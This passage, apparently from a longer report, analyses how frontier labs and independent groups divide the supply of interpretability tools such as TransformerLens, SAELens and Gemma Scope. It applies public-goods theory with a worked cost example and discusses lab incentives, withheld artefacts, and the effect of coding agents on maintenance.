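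Researchers don't cite every tool they use, and they cite some they don't use. For example, *MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the Technical University of Darmstadt for combining interpretability methods. The paper cites TransformerLens, nnsight, nnterp, SAELens and Neuronpedia, but the framework runs on only nnsight, nnterp and SAELens. Its three demonstrations used models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, and one also used a Gemma Scope dictionary. Large developers therefore supplied the models and the dictionary, while independent groups supplied the interpretability software that connected them.

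Famous names and big launches attract GitHub stars, which is probably why OpenAI's inactive Transformer Debugger has more of them than TransformerLens. Libraries with similar star counts can also have very different download counts. In spring 2025, SAELens had 313 stars and a rival library, dictionary-learning, had 253, but SAELens had 87 times as many downloads. Perhaps dictionary-learning's users copied the code directly from GitHub.

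All the measures show that several independent libraries have many users, but they give different numbers. They can't establish the labs' share because they exclude what the labs supply most. For example, downloading Gemma Scope from Hugging Face or looking up a feature on Neuronpedia doesn't add to any PyPI total for Google. The labs therefore look like smaller suppliers than independent groups when measured by package counts, though they look like larger ones when measured by stars.

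Published reviews of the field's tools mostly don't measure how much large developers supply. Poché and colleagues compare 12 libraries for finding concepts inside models, none of them a frontier lab's product, but they leave out trained dictionaries. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of the research literature, calls TransformerLens a key practical tool. Sawant and Krejčí set out to record whether each method has an open implementation, but not who paid for it or maintains it.

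### Does the largest member pay the most?

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) proposed a theory of who pays for shared goods to explain why the United States paid so much of NATO's costs. They treated defence as a public good, since every ally benefits once it exists and protecting one more costs little. They predicted that the "larger" member, meaning the one that values the good more in absolute terms, would pay a larger share of the costs than it received of the benefits.

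A released SAE is a public good, since anyone can download it and another copy costs almost nothing. Suppose a lab and a university both want SAEs for the same model, and each SAE costs $23,000 to train. The most useful layers come first, so each SAE is worth less than the one before it. The $n$th is worth $60 - 4n$ thousand dollars to the lab and half as much to the university.

| SAE | Worth to the lab | Worth to the university | Worth to both together |
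|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| 4th | 44 | 22 | 66 |
| 9th | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| 10th | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 11th | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 12th | 12 | 6 | 18 |

If each worked alone, the lab would train nine SAEs and the university three. If they share, the university has no reason to train any, because it can use the lab's nine for free and a tenth SAE is worth only $10,000 to it. The lab still trains nine and pays the whole cost, but gets two-thirds of the benefit.

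Sharing also leaves the lab and the university with too few SAEs. The tenth and eleventh would be worth $30,000 and $24,000 to the two combined, more than the $23,000 each SAE would cost. Neither institution would gain enough on its own to pay for one, so they would have to agree to split the cost.

Real cases are less extreme, partly because spending more on a shared good leaves less for everything else. In Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1964, the United States accounted for 60 per cent of the NATO countries' combined output and about 71 per cent of their defence spending. Portugal, one of the exceptions, had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest share of its income on defence.

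Trained artefacts fit the theory best. Google trained dictionaries for every layer of several Gemma models, and outsiders used them instead of repeating the work. Independent researchers have concentrated on models that Google hadn't covered, including Gemma 4, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that too few artefacts will be supplied, and the lack of a full set of dictionaries for Gemma 4 is consistent with that.

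But smaller groups do more than the example suggests. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, covering every layer. Together they have about 21 million features, a third as many as Gemma Scope 2 has across ten models. This is consistent with the theory, because each model's dictionaries are a separate good. Dictionaries for Gemma are no use to someone who studies Llama, so OpenMOSS couldn't rely on Google's. The group that cares most about Llama may be at a university.

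Access libraries don't fit the theory if "largest" means richest. Google or Anthropic could easily pay TransformerLens' whole budget, yet most of the money has come from charitable funds and individuals. The theory can still hold if "largest" means the member that values the library most, as its definition says. A lab with good internal software may place little value on a public library, while independent researchers can't work without one, so they would count as the larger member. But nobody can observe these values directly, and if we infer them from who paid, the theory will fit every case and can't predict who will pay.

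Hosting is not a public good, because every extra user takes up time on a graphics processor and the host can limit access, as both NDIF and Neuronpedia do. The theory of public goods therefore explains little about services like these.

Buchholz and Sandler (2016), in *Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy*, show that wealth is only one of several factors that determine who contributes to a shared good. In one example, three people have incomes of 1, 2 and 3, and the poorest cares most about the good. The poorest contributes 0.4, the second 0.2 and the richest nothing. The result is similar when everyone cares equally but the poorest is the most productive, with contributions of about 0.44, 0.17 and 0.

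Differences in productivity help to explain how labs and independent groups divide the work. Google has chips, storage and engineers who already run training jobs of this size, so it probably gets more from each dollar it spends on dictionaries than a university does. It has no such advantage in answering users' questions about a library, which a maintainer who talks to those users every week may well do better.

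### What labs gain from releasing tools

Buchholz and Sandler also consider contributors who benefit privately from giving, such as a country that cuts its carbon emissions and gets cleaner air at home. Contributors with more private benefit to gain give more. Frontier labs could benefit from their releases in at least three ways.

Recruitment is one benefit of releasing tools. Nanda joined Google DeepMind after writing TransformerLens, and Callum McDougall, who had taught with it, became first author of the Gemma Scope 2 report. TransformerLens was built independently, but a lab can expect the same benefit from its own releases, because people who use them learn its methods and models before they apply for a job. Smaller companies recruit this way openly. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a detailed account of its engineering work, ends with an invitation to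 apply.

A lab can also get free testing. Outsiders found weaknesses in the Jacobian lens and proposed improvements, work that Anthropic would otherwise have had to pay its own researchers to do.

The third benefit is credibility, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for handing Petri to Meridian Labs.

Labs mostly support their own models, as we would expect if private benefits matter. Google made dictionaries for Gemma, Alibaba made them for Qwen, and researchers at Meta trained transcoders for Llama. A developer that cared only about the public good would support the models researchers most wanted to study, including some of its competitors' models. The pattern isn't conclusive evidence of private motives, because a company's staff also know their own models best. Anthropic released natural language autoencoders for other companies' models, but it has no open-weight model of its own.

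Private benefits also explain the lack of upkeep. A launch brings far more attention, citations and job applicants than fixing a bug two years later. The suppliers that do maintain their tools usually rely on the public version themselves. UK AISI runs its own tests with Inspect, and Decode's website depends on interp-engine. Anthropic kept developing Petri while using it to assess each new Claude model. A supplier's own use of the public version may be the best predictor of whether a tool will still work in three years.

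Gemma Scope 2 fits this account least well. Google's researchers released it for the community to use after they themselves had become much less hopeful about SAEs. The release may also have made Gemma more attractive to researchers, but that seems a small benefit for a project that involved 110 petabytes of data. Google probably had both motives.

### What labs keep inside

Labs don't release the weights of their frontier models or the dictionaries they have trained on them, though these are the most useful things for studying those models. OpenAI has not released its GPT-4 SAE, nor has Anthropic released the 30-million-feature transcoder it used on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

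In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of the model. Both reasons also apply to trained dictionaries, which could help rivals and people looking for ways around a model's safeguards.

The NDIF team replies that companies could run researchers' experiments on the companies' own servers. This would protect the weights but does less to answer the competition argument. But that argument should weaken as a model ages. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and its internals are worth less to a rival now than they were then, unless Anthropic's newer models share much of its design.

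Some internal tools, such as Anthropic's Garcon, stay private for a duller reason: they work only with the company's own systems.

Organizations other than frontier labs also withhold some of their work. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open program for serving language models, to save activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, and then trained an SAE on them. It explained the design in detail but didn't announce a release of the code or the SAE.

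Its figures also show that one SAE for a very large model needn't cost much. Ten machines with eight graphics processors each could save the activations for 3 billion tokens in about six hours, which comes to $1,440 at $3 an hour per processor. The compressed data took up about 33 TB, which would cost $660 a month to store at typical cloud prices. Training the SAE would cost extra, and these activations came from a single layer. Still, the main obstacle for a university would be the engineering, which took specialists who understood how SGLang splits and combines users' requests.

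### How coding agents change the cost of upkeep

Engineering work is the barrier to releasing tools that AI coding agents are most likely to reduce. Anthropic's HeadVis, like Garcon, needs code that depends on how each user runs their models. Anthropic didn't release Garcon, but it released the rest of HeadVis and left that code for users' agents to write. Labs can now release tools that they would once have kept internal because of the work needed to make them run elsewhere.

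This shifts the work to users. If 50 groups each have an agent write the missing code, they will produce 50 versions with different mistakes. When one group fixes an error, the others don't get the fix, and Anthropic's repository is closed to contributions. With a shared library, one correction reaches everyone who updates. Anthropic itself relies on such a library when it directs HeadVis users who need a dictionary to SAELens.

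Independent maintainers are adopting agents too. Besides Larson's Claude tool for TransformerLens adapters, NDIF offers Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex instructions for using nnsight, and a guide for agents on how the library works. These should mean fewer basic questions for staff to answer, although somebody has to update the instructions whenever nnsight changes.

Agents that help volunteers write code faster can still make a maintainer's job harder. Suppose, for illustration, that volunteers send in ten adapters a month, and each takes ten hours to write and two to review. The volunteers spend 100 hours and the maintainer spends 20. If agents cut the writing to one hour per adapter and the volunteers then send in 50, their total falls to 50 hours, but the maintainer's rises to 100. The backlog that Bryce Meyer inherited at TransformerLens shows that reviewing was a bottleneck even without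 agents.

Automated tests like those in TransformerLens and Decode can do part of the reviewing. But they can miss an experiment that runs correctly and measures the wrong thing, so projects will still need experienced maintainers.

Agents help much less with trained artefacts. They can write the training code for a set of dictionaries, but the chips and storage cost the same. If code becomes cheap to write while computing stays expensive, independent groups will find it easier to build and repair libraries, and large developers' advantage will be even more concentrated in the components that take a lot of computing to train.

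Labs now also help maintain the tools through their AI agents. When Larson uses Claude to draft an adapter, Anthropic supplies some of the labour, but as a paid product whose price it can change or which it can withdraw. Maintainers are less dependent on Anthropic for this work than on Google for transcoders, because they can switch to another company's agent or to an open-weight model, and the code they have already written will keep working.
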